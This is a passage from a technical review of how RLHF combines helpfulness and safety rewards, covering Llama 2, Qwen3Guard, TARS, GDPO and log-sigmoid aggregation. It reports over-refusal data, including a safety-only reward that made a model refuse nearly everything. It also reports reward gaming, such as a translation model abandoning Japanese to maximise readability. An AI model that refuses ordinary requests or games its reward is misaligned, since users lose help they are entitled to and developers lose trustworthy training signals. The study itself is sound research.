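The lecture about pizza is a false refusal, which Touvron and colleagues define as declining a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and applied it to versions of the model trained with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples in six steps. Every version used the same amount of helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples.

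More safety data raised the average safety score, and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, false refusals rose from 0.006% to about 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 borderline prompts written to sound dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, they rose from 15% to 27%.

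A model can get noticeably worse at a small class of requests while its average helpfulness holds steady. The Llama 2 paper acknowledges that the safety tuning sometimes "goes too far" and that users may find the model overly cautious.

The selection rule gives no direct reward for helpfulness on tagged prompts, which could contribute to false refusals, but the experiment cannot show that it did, because it varied the data and did not test a different rule. The paper describes the experiment as part of the RLHF stage, yet for the data mix it refers to the procedure for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, so the rule may have played no part. The false-refusal rate of 15% at the low end also suggests that much of the problem had other causes.

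The finished chat models also went through other kinds of safety training. Annotators wrote example answers to adversarial prompts. In context distillation, Meta generated answers with an added instruction to be safe, then trained the model to give such answers without the instruction. Meta found that this increased false refusals on helpful prompts, so it used the method only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original. For most of the project, Meta also used rejection sampling, which generates several answers and fine-tunes the model on the best one. It added reinforcement learning with the formula above only toward the end.

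In a slightly more relevant comparison, Touvron and colleagues scored two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The adversarial prompts raised the safety scores and reduced the number of very unsafe responses, with no visible loss of helpfulness. This supports training on such prompts, but both versions again presumably used the same rule for choosing between the two scores, so the comparison doesn't test that rule.

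The paper and its appendix contain no ablation of the rule, such as a run that replaces it with a weighted sum and leaves everything else unchanged. They also don't compare different thresholds in training, though Meta did run ablations on the reward models' training losses. Llama 2 therefore shows that developers can build a working chat model with a selection rule, but not that the rule is better than the alternatives.

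### Capping the reward of unsafe answers and refusals

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) tests more directly what happens when a reward ignores helpfulness. It introduces guard models that classify prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detect refusals. The researchers used one of them to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

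Their simpler reward is 1 if the guard model judges both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score H from a separate reward model:

- min(−10, H), if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, H), if the answer is a refusal
- H, otherwise

The minimum caps the helpfulness score, whereas Llama 2's rule replaces one score with the other. Under the cap, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 8 gets −10, a refusal with a score of 3 gets −5, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal keeps its score.

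The table shows the results, in percent, for the mode without written reasoning. WildGuard is an independent guard model, the second safety judge is a much larger Qwen model, and Arena-Hard measures how often the model's answers to general requests beat a baseline's.

| Training reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen judge) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
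| Safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Training with a reward for safety alone made the model refuse nearly everything. The hybrid reward brought the refusal rate below that of the original model and kept most of the gain in safety. How much it kept depends on the judge, since WildGuard rated about 2% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe and the Qwen judge rated 13.5% unsafe. The model also lost some ability. With written reasoning, its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

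These results suggest a similar risk for Llama 2's tagged prompts, where the reward also depends only on safety. But Llama 2 was also trained on ordinary prompts with a reward for helpfulness, which may have kept it from refusing everything. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, and on those the cap also penalizes refusals that many people would call correct. The policy gets the highest reward for a safe answer that isn't a refusal, such as an explanation of the risks or a legal alternative.

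The hybrid rule gives nearly all unsafe answers a reward of exactly −10, so the policy gains nothing by making a very harmful answer slightly less harmful. Llama 2's rule rewards that improvement because the safety score still varies below the threshold. When all responses to a prompt score −10, they also provide no training signal, so the Qwen team removed prompts on which the original model's eight responses were all safe or all unsafe.

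The effect of the caps also depends on the helpfulness model's arbitrary offset. Suppose a safe answer has a helpfulness score of 1 and an unsafe one has a score of 8, so that they receive rewards of 1 and −10. If the helpfulness model scored every response 12 points lower, the safe answer would receive −11, which is less than the −10 the unsafe one would still receive. The values −5 and −10 therefore make sense only if the developers know the reward model's usual range of scores.

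### Choosing the reward by the type of prompt

Llama 2's rule checks the prompt and then the response. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use only the prompt to choose between rewards. Their method, TARS, trains a small model to reason about safety before it answers. Responses to harmful prompts receive a safety reward, and responses to harmless prompts receive the sigmoid of a general preference score. Any response with the wrong format receives zero.

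The safety reward comes from a moderation service that rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus that rating. An answer rated 0.09 gets 1 and one rated 0.11 gets 0.89, a much smaller jump than Llama 2's can be. But TARS has no equivalent of the 0.15 check, so an unsafe answer to a prompt from the harmless set is penalized only to the extent that the preference model scores it lower.

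Kim and colleagues had the same problem as the Qwen team. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. A model can earn a high safety reward in many easy ways. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, it could apologize, return a blank answer, or remark that cocktails are sweet, all of which are harmless.

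To fix this, they mixed in harmless prompts, including ambiguous ones that sound toxic but aren't. They tried mixtures with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts. With a larger share of harmful prompts, the model resisted attacks better but also refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for this kind of overcaution. Adding the ambiguous prompts lowered refusals without reducing safety.

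In TARS, the mixture of prompts largely sets the balance between helpfulness and safety, as the weights do in a weighted sum. This happens because a single network answers both harmful and harmless prompts, and what it learns on one kind affects how it answers the other. Under ideal conditions, the share of harmful prompts should have no effect on how the model answers harmless ones, because the formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately.

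Kim and colleagues argue that separate rewards work better than one preference score for all prompts. Their evidence is modest. When they used the preference model on harmful prompts too, the tradeoffs between safety and refusals were close to those from the split reward. The main benefit of splitting was a wider range of tradeoffs, which let them increase safety further by giving up more helpfulness. All of these runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the benefit might differ for larger ones.

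### Rewards that count only past a threshold

A further option is to count both scores but make one conditional on the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA that is mainly about normalizing multiple rewards, describe the general form. For two rewards r_k and r_l and a threshold t, the conditioned version of r_k is

r_k, if r_l ≥ t

0, otherwise

The total reward is the sum of r_l and the conditioned r_k. Developers typically put the condition on the easier reward, so that the policy earns it only after doing well enough on the harder one.

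This would reverse the ranking in the mathematics example from the previous section, where short, well-formatted wrong answers scored higher than correct answers that broke the format and length rules. If format and length count only when the answer is correct, the wrong answers score 0 and the correct ones still score 1. In the group of two correct and six wrong answers, group normalization then gives the correct answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

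Liu and colleagues tested conditioning on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy and for short answers. They found that giving the prioritized reward a larger weight did not always work, because the model could keep optimizing the easier reward. Models trained with the conditioned reward did better on the prioritized objective than models trained with a larger weight alone. With conditioning, changing the weights also had a more predictable effect on the model's behavior.

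Applied to helpfulness and safety, the rule would count the helpfulness score only if the safety score reached the threshold. Unlike Llama 2's rule, it would continue to reward safety above that point. With the 0.15 threshold and scores between 0 and 1, the mild roast jokes would score 0.91 + 0.48 = 1.39 and the insult about wrinkles 0.18 + 0.66 = 0.84, with or without a tag. But above the threshold the rule just adds the two scores, so a very helpful answer can again make up for being less safe. The Ponzi explanation would score 1.19, and only a threshold above 0.21 would exclude its helpfulness score.

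The zero in the formula also causes a problem with raw scores, because they can be negative. A safe response with a raw helpfulness score of −3 loses 3 points, while an equally unhelpful response below the safety threshold loses nothing. Conditioning makes sense only if the conditioned reward can't go below zero, as with the accuracy, format and length rewards, or with a score that has gone through a sigmoid.

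Safety also differs from mathematics in that the condition depends on a learned score, whereas a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct. At a threshold of 0.15, Llama 2's safety model missed 45% of unsafe responses. If the score used here missed the same share, those responses would receive the full reward for helpfulness. Raising the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also withhold that reward from more safe answers, which would bring back the pressure toward refusals.

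## Logits, whitening and a common scale for the scores

After Llama 2's rule chooses a score for each response, Meta applies the logit to return that score to an unbounded scale, then whitens the scores to give them a fixed spread across a batch. Meta then subtracts the KL penalty.

### Undoing the sigmoid

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so it recovers the reward model's raw score. The values between 0 and 1 only make the rule easier to state, because a threshold of 0.15 on the sigmoid value is equivalent to one of −1.73 on the raw score.

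The logit stretches the ends of the sigmoid scale. It maps 0.9 to 2.20 and 0.999 to 6.91, so raising a score from 0.9 to 0.999 adds 4.71 logits, more than the 3.93 added by raising it from 0.15 to 0.9. On a tagged prompt, the policy can therefore gain more by making a safe answer look almost perfectly safe than by turning a clearly unsafe answer into a safe one. The log-sigmoid, covered in the next section, compresses the top of the scale instead.

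The stretching also magnifies errors near the ends of the scale. If a reward model wrongly raises a score from 0.50 to 0.51, the logit rises by 0.04, but the same error from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by 0.70. Scores near the ends were probably common in Llama 2, because Meta added a margin to the reward models' training loss that required larger gaps between clearly different responses. Meta found that the margin pushed scores toward the two extremes, and that a larger margin pushed them further. It recommended future work on calibration, since algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which it used for Llama 2, can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

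Training on the sigmoid values themselves would have the opposite problem. Raising a safety score from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about ten and adds 2.3 to the logit, but it adds less than 0.01 to the sigmoid value. The policy would therefore gain almost no reward for making a very dangerous answer less dangerous.

### Whitening and the KL penalty

Meta says that whitening makes training more stable and balances the scores properly against the KL penalty. Without whitening, a batch full of extreme logits could move the model much further than an ordinary batch would, because larger rewards cause larger changes to the policy.

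The second reason follows from the training objective. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of s. Dividing them by s gives

average of r / s − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and multiplying the whole expression by s, which doesn't change the best policy, gives

average of r − s · β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Whitening scores with a standard deviation of 3 has the same effect as tripling β. Without whitening, a new reward model whose scores had twice the spread would halve the penalty's strength relative to the reward, so developers would have to retune β each time they retrained a reward model. Subtracting the mean does not change the best policy, because it shifts every score by the same constant.

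If whitening uses the standard deviation of each new batch, however, the strength of the penalty drifts during training. Suppose the policy improves until most of its answers score about the same, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5. With β at 0.01, the penalty coefficient on the raw scale falls from 0.02 to 0.005. Whitening then magnifies the remaining differences between answers, even if they are mostly noise in the reward model.

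Meta doesn't say which responses it used to compute the mean and standard deviation for whitening. Its PPO batches contained 512 responses, split into mini-batches of 64, and it could have used either. Meta also doesn't say whether these statistics stayed fixed or whether it kept separate ones for the two reward models. Llama 2's formula chooses between the two scores before whitening, which suggests that Meta computed one set of statistics for both.

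Papers define "whitening" differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as giving rewards, or the training signals computed from them, a mean of zero and a variance of one. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes reward whitening from reward normalization. In normalization, developers estimate the mean and standard deviation before reinforcement learning starts and then keep them constant. In whitening, they rescale the rewards within each training batch to a standard deviation of 1, which lets the penalty drift, while normalization does not.

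*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI project on summarizing forum posts, describes another version of whitening. Its code whitens the rewards in each mini-batch by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and optionally adding the mean back. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which an AI judge preferred less often. At equal lengths, models with and without whitening performed similarly.

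One possible cause, which the paper doesn't test, is that some implementations whiten the reward for every token. Suppose a response of 50 tokens earns 2 on its last token and 0 on the others. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so whitening the rewards and adding the mean back gives each of the first 49 tokens a reward of −0.10. Each extra token now adds a penalty that the original reward didn't contain. Llama 2's formula whitens one score per response, so it should not have this side effect.

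### Why a pooled batch doesn't equalize the two models

Whitening the chosen scores together fixes their overall spread, but scores from the two reward models can still have different spreads. For example, suppose a batch has two responses to a tagged prompt, with safety logits of −4 and 4, and two responses to an ordinary prompt, with helpfulness logits of −1 and 1. The mean of the four scores is 0 and their standard deviation is √((16 + 16 + 1 + 1) / 4) ≈ 2.92.

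| Response | Logit | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer, tagged prompt | −4 | −1.37 |
| Safe answer, tagged prompt | 4 | 1.37 |
| Unhelpful answer, ordinary prompt | −1 | −0.34 |
| Helpful answer, ordinary prompt | 1 | 0.34 |

After whitening, the safety scores are still four times as far apart as the helpfulness scores. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either answer to each prompt and β = 1, the optimal policy favors the safe answer by about 16 to 1 and the helpful one by only 2 to 1.

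The mix of prompts changes the size of the whitened scores but not this ratio. If only a tenth of the responses came from tagged prompts, the pooled standard deviation would be 1.58, and the whitened values would be ±2.53 for safety and ±0.63 for helpfulness. The same helpful answer would receive almost twice the reward it did before, only because the batch contained fewer safety prompts.

A fourfold difference could reflect a clearer preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 8 logits means that people would choose the safe answer 99.97% of the time, and a gap of 2 means that they would choose the helpful one 88% of the time. But the difference could also come from an overconfident safety model, or from a training loss that spread its scores further apart. Whitening rescales the scores in the same way whatever the cause.

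Whitening each model's scores separately after the rule chooses which to use would make all four values ±1, but it could undo the safety check on untagged prompts. Suppose the safety logits in a batch average −3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the helpfulness logits average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. One answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.10, or −2.20 as a logit, so it fails the check and the rule uses that score. Another answer passes the check and has a helpfulness logit of −0.85. The second answer ranks higher if the scores are whitened together. If they are whitened separately, the unsafe answer gets 0.40 and the acceptable one −1.85, so the unsafe answer ranks higher because it is less unsafe than the average for its group.

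### Normalizing before or after the sum

A combination rule that adds scores can also rescale them either before or after adding. The common method adds the rewards for each response, then applies GRPO's group normalization to the totals. Each normalized total is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that adding unscaled rewards favors those with a large spread. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 4 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, the total has a standard deviation of √17 ≈ 4.12, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.97 with safety and 0.24 with helpfulness. Dividing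 each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 1 / √2, or 0.71.

They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its English paraphrases scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred GRPO's translations over those of the original model 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the two rewards were normalized separately.

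Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trace the imbalance to the formula's denominator. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward on a large scale can determine most of it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for about 91% of the variance. Their method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale, but leaves the numerator unchanged. Every response in a group shares the denominator, so this changes how strongly a prompt affects training but not how much each reward counts in ranking the responses. For example, a safety score with four times the spread of the helpfulness score would still dominate the ranking.

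### GDPO

NVIDIA's GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward before adding it to the others, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales the results across the batch. For a response with n rewards,

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

A = w₁ · A₁ + … + wₙ · Aₙ

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A)

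The group contains the responses to one prompt, and the batch contains the groups for many prompts. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some training runs failed to converge without it.

Their main example has two responses, each given two rewards of 0 or 1. In the first case, the responses have totals of 0 and 1. In the second, they have totals of 0 and 2, so one response fails both criteria and the other meets both.

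| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, so doubling the gap makes no difference. GDPO normalizes the two rewards separately. In the first case, one reward is the same for both responses and contributes nothing. In the second, each reward contributes 0.71 and the sum is twice as large. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.)

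*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, makes a more general version of the argument. If training adds the rewards before normalizing them, it can't distinguish two responses that have the same weighted total but different individual rewards. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them usually preserves the difference.

GDPO does not always separate responses that GRPO treats as equal. Liu and colleagues describe three responses, two that score 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and one that scores the reverse. Each totals 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say that GDPO would not. But GDPO normalizes the first reward to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. With equal weights, these cancel, so GDPO's final advantages are zero too.

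In NVIDIA's experiments, GDPO generally did better than GRPO. The table gives some of the main results in percent, with the tool-calling figures averaged over five runs. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and Taco is a set of programming problems.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
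| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Taco, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 11.8 | 10.8 |

Before this training, the smaller DeepSeek model solved 29.8% of the AIME problems, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit. GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lost nearly seven points. On a few benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. On the tool-calling task, the resulting model reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format because it never learned the required one.

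Later comparisons are less favorable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved on four benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Verma's book about reinforcement learning failures lists four GDPO runs and titles its chapter on the method "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

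Equal influence isn't always desirable, either. Suppose two answers to a gardening question have safety logits of 5.1 and 5.0 and helpfulness logits of −1 and 1. People would find the first answer safer 52% of the time and the second more helpful 88% of the time. Adding the raw scores favors the second answer by 1.9. But GDPO normalizes each score separately, which makes the two gaps equal, so the answers tie. On harmless prompts, where nearly every answer is safe, GDPO can give noise in the safety score as much influence as a real difference in helpfulness.

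### A common scale still allows compensation

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to using a weighted sum whose weights change with each prompt. A high score on one objective can still make up for a low score on the other, but how high it must be depends on the other responses in the group.

The three responses to a borderline request from the section on weighted sums show this. Full compliance scored 5 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the refusal scored −1 and 5, and the careful partial answer scored 1.5 on both. Here are their scores after group normalization, using the population standard deviation:

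| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1.29 | −1.15 | 0.14 |
| Refusal | −1.15 | 1.29 | 0.14 |
| Careful partial answer | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.27 |

Both scores already had the same spread, so scale wasn't the problem. The compliant response still gets a positive advantage even though it is less safe than the reference response, and training would make the balanced answer less likely. GDPO's batch step doesn't help because each group's sums already average zero, so the step only divides them all by the same positive number.

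*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) addresses such cancellation by removing responses with conflicting signals. One version ignores any response that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. A milder version divides the absolute value of the weighted sum by the sum of the absolute values and ignores the response if the ratio is at or below a threshold, such as 0.8. For full compliance, that ratio is 0.14 / 2.44, or about 0.06. Both versions also reduce the update for prompts that have lost many responses.

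In this example, either version of the filter would drop the refusal and the unsafe compliant answer, so the unsafe answer would no longer earn a positive advantage. Only the partial answer would be left, because it is slightly below average on both scores, which counts as agreement. Training would still make it less likely. Larger groups would often contain answers that are above average on both scores, and the filter works as intended for those.

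The researchers tested the method with reward models for usefulness and harmlessness, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of GRPO and GDPO on those two objectives. The table gives the average of the two scores over three sets of test prompts.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 |

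For the Qwen model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both objectives in all three test sets. For the Llama model, GDPO scored higher on usefulness and lower on harmlessness in every set, and the average hardly changed. On general instructions, for example, usefulness rose from 5.514 to 5.596 and harmlessness fell from 6.272 to 6.212. These differences are small, and the scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they don't establish that people would notice a difference.

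Liu, Liu and colleagues also measured how often a response had advantages with opposite signs. In tool calling, most of these conflicts occurred early in training for some models. Conflicts between usefulness and harmlessness continued throughout training, even though the prompts were general instructions and not attempts to provoke unsafe answers.

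## Adding log-sigmoid scores as a logical AND

Rescaling two scores changes how much extra helpfulness it takes to offset a loss of safety, but a large enough gain still offsets it. Wang and colleagues instead transform each score so that such a gain can add only a limited amount to the total reward. They derive the transformation from developers' goal of training models to give responses that are good in every respect. They subtract a reference response's score from each raw score, take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference, and add up the results.

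### Keeping only the good responses

Imagine a person who reads everything the starting model writes and throws away each response that isn't good. What remains follows the starting model's distribution conditional on "good", and Wang and colleagues make this distribution the goal of training. Write G = 1 if a response is good. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, G = 1) = π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y) / Z(x)

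where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and people would call one of them good 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. The target distribution then contains them in a ratio of 3 to 1.

To control how strongly training favors good responses, the researchers raise the probability of "good" to a power:

target(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β) / Z(x)

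At β = 1 this is the filter just described. At β = 0.5 the formula squares the probability, which gives the chance that two independent judgments are both "good". At β = 0.1 a response has to pass ten such judgments, and the ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

The next step is to find a reward u that leads to this target. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(u / β), so it matches the target if exp(u / β) equals P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β) for every response. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

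u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y)

So the reward is the log-probability that the response is good. It is 0 for a response that is certain to be good, −0.69 for one with a 50% chance of being good and −4.61 for one with a 1% chance. No other reward leads to this target, except those that differ only by a constant for each prompt, which wouldn't affect the policy.

The link between rewards and log-probabilities is older than language models trained with RLHF. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step in a sequence of decisions a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, and defines the probability of "yes" as exp(reward). Requiring "yes" at every step multiplies these probabilities, so the rewards in the exponent add up. Korbak and Perez apply the idea to language models, with the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that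 a text is not offensive. Both papers start with a reward and interpret it as a probability, whereas Wang and colleagues first define "good" and then derive the reward from that definition.

### From comparisons to the log-sigmoid

If annotators have labeled single responses as good or bad, the sigmoid of the raw score is the probability of "good", and the reward is log σ(r(x, y)). The safety model described in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on such labels, so the formula would apply directly to its scores.

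A Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities only for pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response, y_ref(x). The Bradley-Terry model then supplies the missing probability:

P(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) = r(x, y_ref(x))

The difference inside the sigmoid is the centered score. Its logarithm after the sigmoid is the reward:

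u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

According to the paper's first theorem, the policy trained with this reward matches the target distribution above if "good" means preferred to the reference response, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

Centering also removes the arbitrary offset, because the reference response's score contains the same one.

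### Why very good answers gain little

Raw and log-sigmoid scores differ most at the top of the scale. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative probability of two responses by the ratio of their odds of beating the reference. Training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies it by the ratio of their probabilities of beating it, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The table shows how strongly each reward favors the better of two responses.

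| Chance of beating the reference | Factor with raw scores | Factor with log-sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 instead of 0.10 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.90 instead of 0.50 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 instead of 0.90 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 instead of 0.99 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

For poor responses, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the two factors are too. For very good responses, the odds keep growing while the probability levels off near 1. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain that people would hardly notice, makes a response about ten times as likely under raw scores but only 1% more likely under log-sigmoid scores.

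The reward cannot exceed zero, which limits how much the policy can gain from a single property. If people prefer a response to the reference half of the time, raising its score can at most double its relative probability at β = 1. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model to earn very high scores therefore gains little.

In practice, Wang and colleagues used much weaker penalties, with β between about 0.014 and 0.11 when they combined helpfulness and harmlessness. At β = 0.1, the factor of 10 for raw scores becomes about 11 billion and the factor of 1.01 becomes 1.09. They needed a smaller β for the transformed reward than for the raw one to move the policy equally far from the starting model, because the policy gains almost nothing by moving further once its responses have nearly maximal rewards.

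A later normalization step can undo this flattening. If GRPO samples two responses with rewards of −0.010 and −0.001, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, group normalization turns the rewards into −1 and 1. It would give the same values to a terrible response and an excellent one.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes using the sigmoid of the centered score as the reward, without the logarithm. Like the log-sigmoid, this reward levels off at high scores, but it also levels off at low ones. For a response with a 1% chance of beating the reference, a small increase in the score raises the reward by about a hundredth as much as it would with the logarithm.

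### Requiring both properties at once

With two reward models, the goal is a response that is good on both helpfulness (G_h = 1) and safety (G_s = 1). By the same argument as before, the right reward is the log-probability that G_h and G_s are both 1.

Each reward model estimates only the chance of a good judgment on its own property, and these two estimates don't determine the probability that both judgments are good. If half of all judges would call a response helpful and half would call it safe, the share who would call it both could be anything from 0 to 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each property is independent of the judgments on the others.

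The independence assumption concerns only the uncertainty that remains once the response is fixed, such as disagreement between annotators who read the same text. Helpfulness and safety can still be correlated across different responses. For example, helpful responses to a request for bomb-making instructions are rarely safe.

Independent probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

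log P(G_h = 1 and G_s = 1 | x, y) = log [P(G_h = 1 | x, y) · P(G_s = 1 | x, y)]

= log σ(r_h − r_h,ref) + log σ(r_s − r_s,ref)

This is the log-sigmoid sum. The second theorem extends it to any number of properties:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

Maximizing this sum trains the model to respond as the starting model would, conditional on the response being good on every property. This result assumes that judgments on the different properties are independent, that the Bradley-Terry model holds for each property, and that training reaches its optimum. Each property can have its own reference response, so a detailed answer might set the threshold for helpfulness and a polite refusal the threshold for safety.

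The method grew out of a workshop paper, *Reward Model Aggregation*, in which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues combine reward models with logical operations and stress the importance of proper reference values. The pair of responses that tied under the sum of raw scores shows that the choice of operation matters a great deal.

| Response | Good on A | Good on B | Good on both | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
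| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.4455 | −0.81 |

At β = 1, training now multiplies the probability of the balanced response relative to the lopsided one by 0.81 / 0.4455, or about 1.8. Under a logical OR, which requires a response to be good on at least one property, the lopsided response would score slightly higher, with a probability of 0.9945 against 0.99.

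A factor of 1.8 is modest. If the starting model produces the lopsided response three times as often as the balanced one, the lopsided response is still more common after training, at 62% to 38%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 395, and the balanced response makes up more than 99% of the two.

The more fundamental change is a limit on how far one property can make up for the other. A product of probabilities can't exceed the smaller of them, so the lopsided response can never have more than a 0.45 chance of being good on both, however high its score on B. A weighted sum of raw scores, by contrast, keeps rising without limit as the score on B rises.

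The rule also works on the three invented answers to a borderline request, which the weighted sum handled poorly. Their scores are already relative to a reference response, so we can use them in the formula unchanged.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5 | −1 | −1.32 |
| Refusal | −1 | 5 | −1.32 |
| Careful partial answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.40 |

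If the starting model produces all three equally often, the best policy at β = 1 gives the partial answer 56% of the time, compared with 23% under the equally weighted sum. At β = 0.1, it almost always gives the partial answer, while the best policy under the weighted sum almost never does.

The rule also breaks the earlier tie between a policy that scores 2 on both properties in every answer and one that alternates between full compliance and refusal. The first now averages −0.25 and the second −1.32. The transformation applies to each response before averaging, so a safe answer to one user no longer makes up for an unsafe answer to another the way it does with raw scores.

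But full compliance and refusal still tie, because a logical AND treats a safety failure and a helpfulness failure as equally bad. Only the reference levels can make safety more important than helpfulness in this formula.

### How the weaker property gets more weight

The slope of the log-sigmoid shows how the rule divides its attention between properties. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), and differentiating the logarithm divides this by σ(z), so

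d/dz log σ(z) = 1 − σ(z)

The right-hand side is the probability that the response is not good on that property. A small increase in a raw score therefore raises the reward by the increase times this probability.

| Centered score | Chance of being good | Log-sigmoid score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
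| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

For the lopsided response, the slope is 0.55 on A and 0.01 on B, so a small improvement on A raises the combined score 55 times as much as an equal improvement on B. The balanced response has a slope of 0.10 on both, so its two properties count equally. The rule acts like a weighted sum whose weights change with each response, with most of the weight on whichever property scores lower. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights also favor whichever property is lagging, but they are set for a whole batch rather than for each response.

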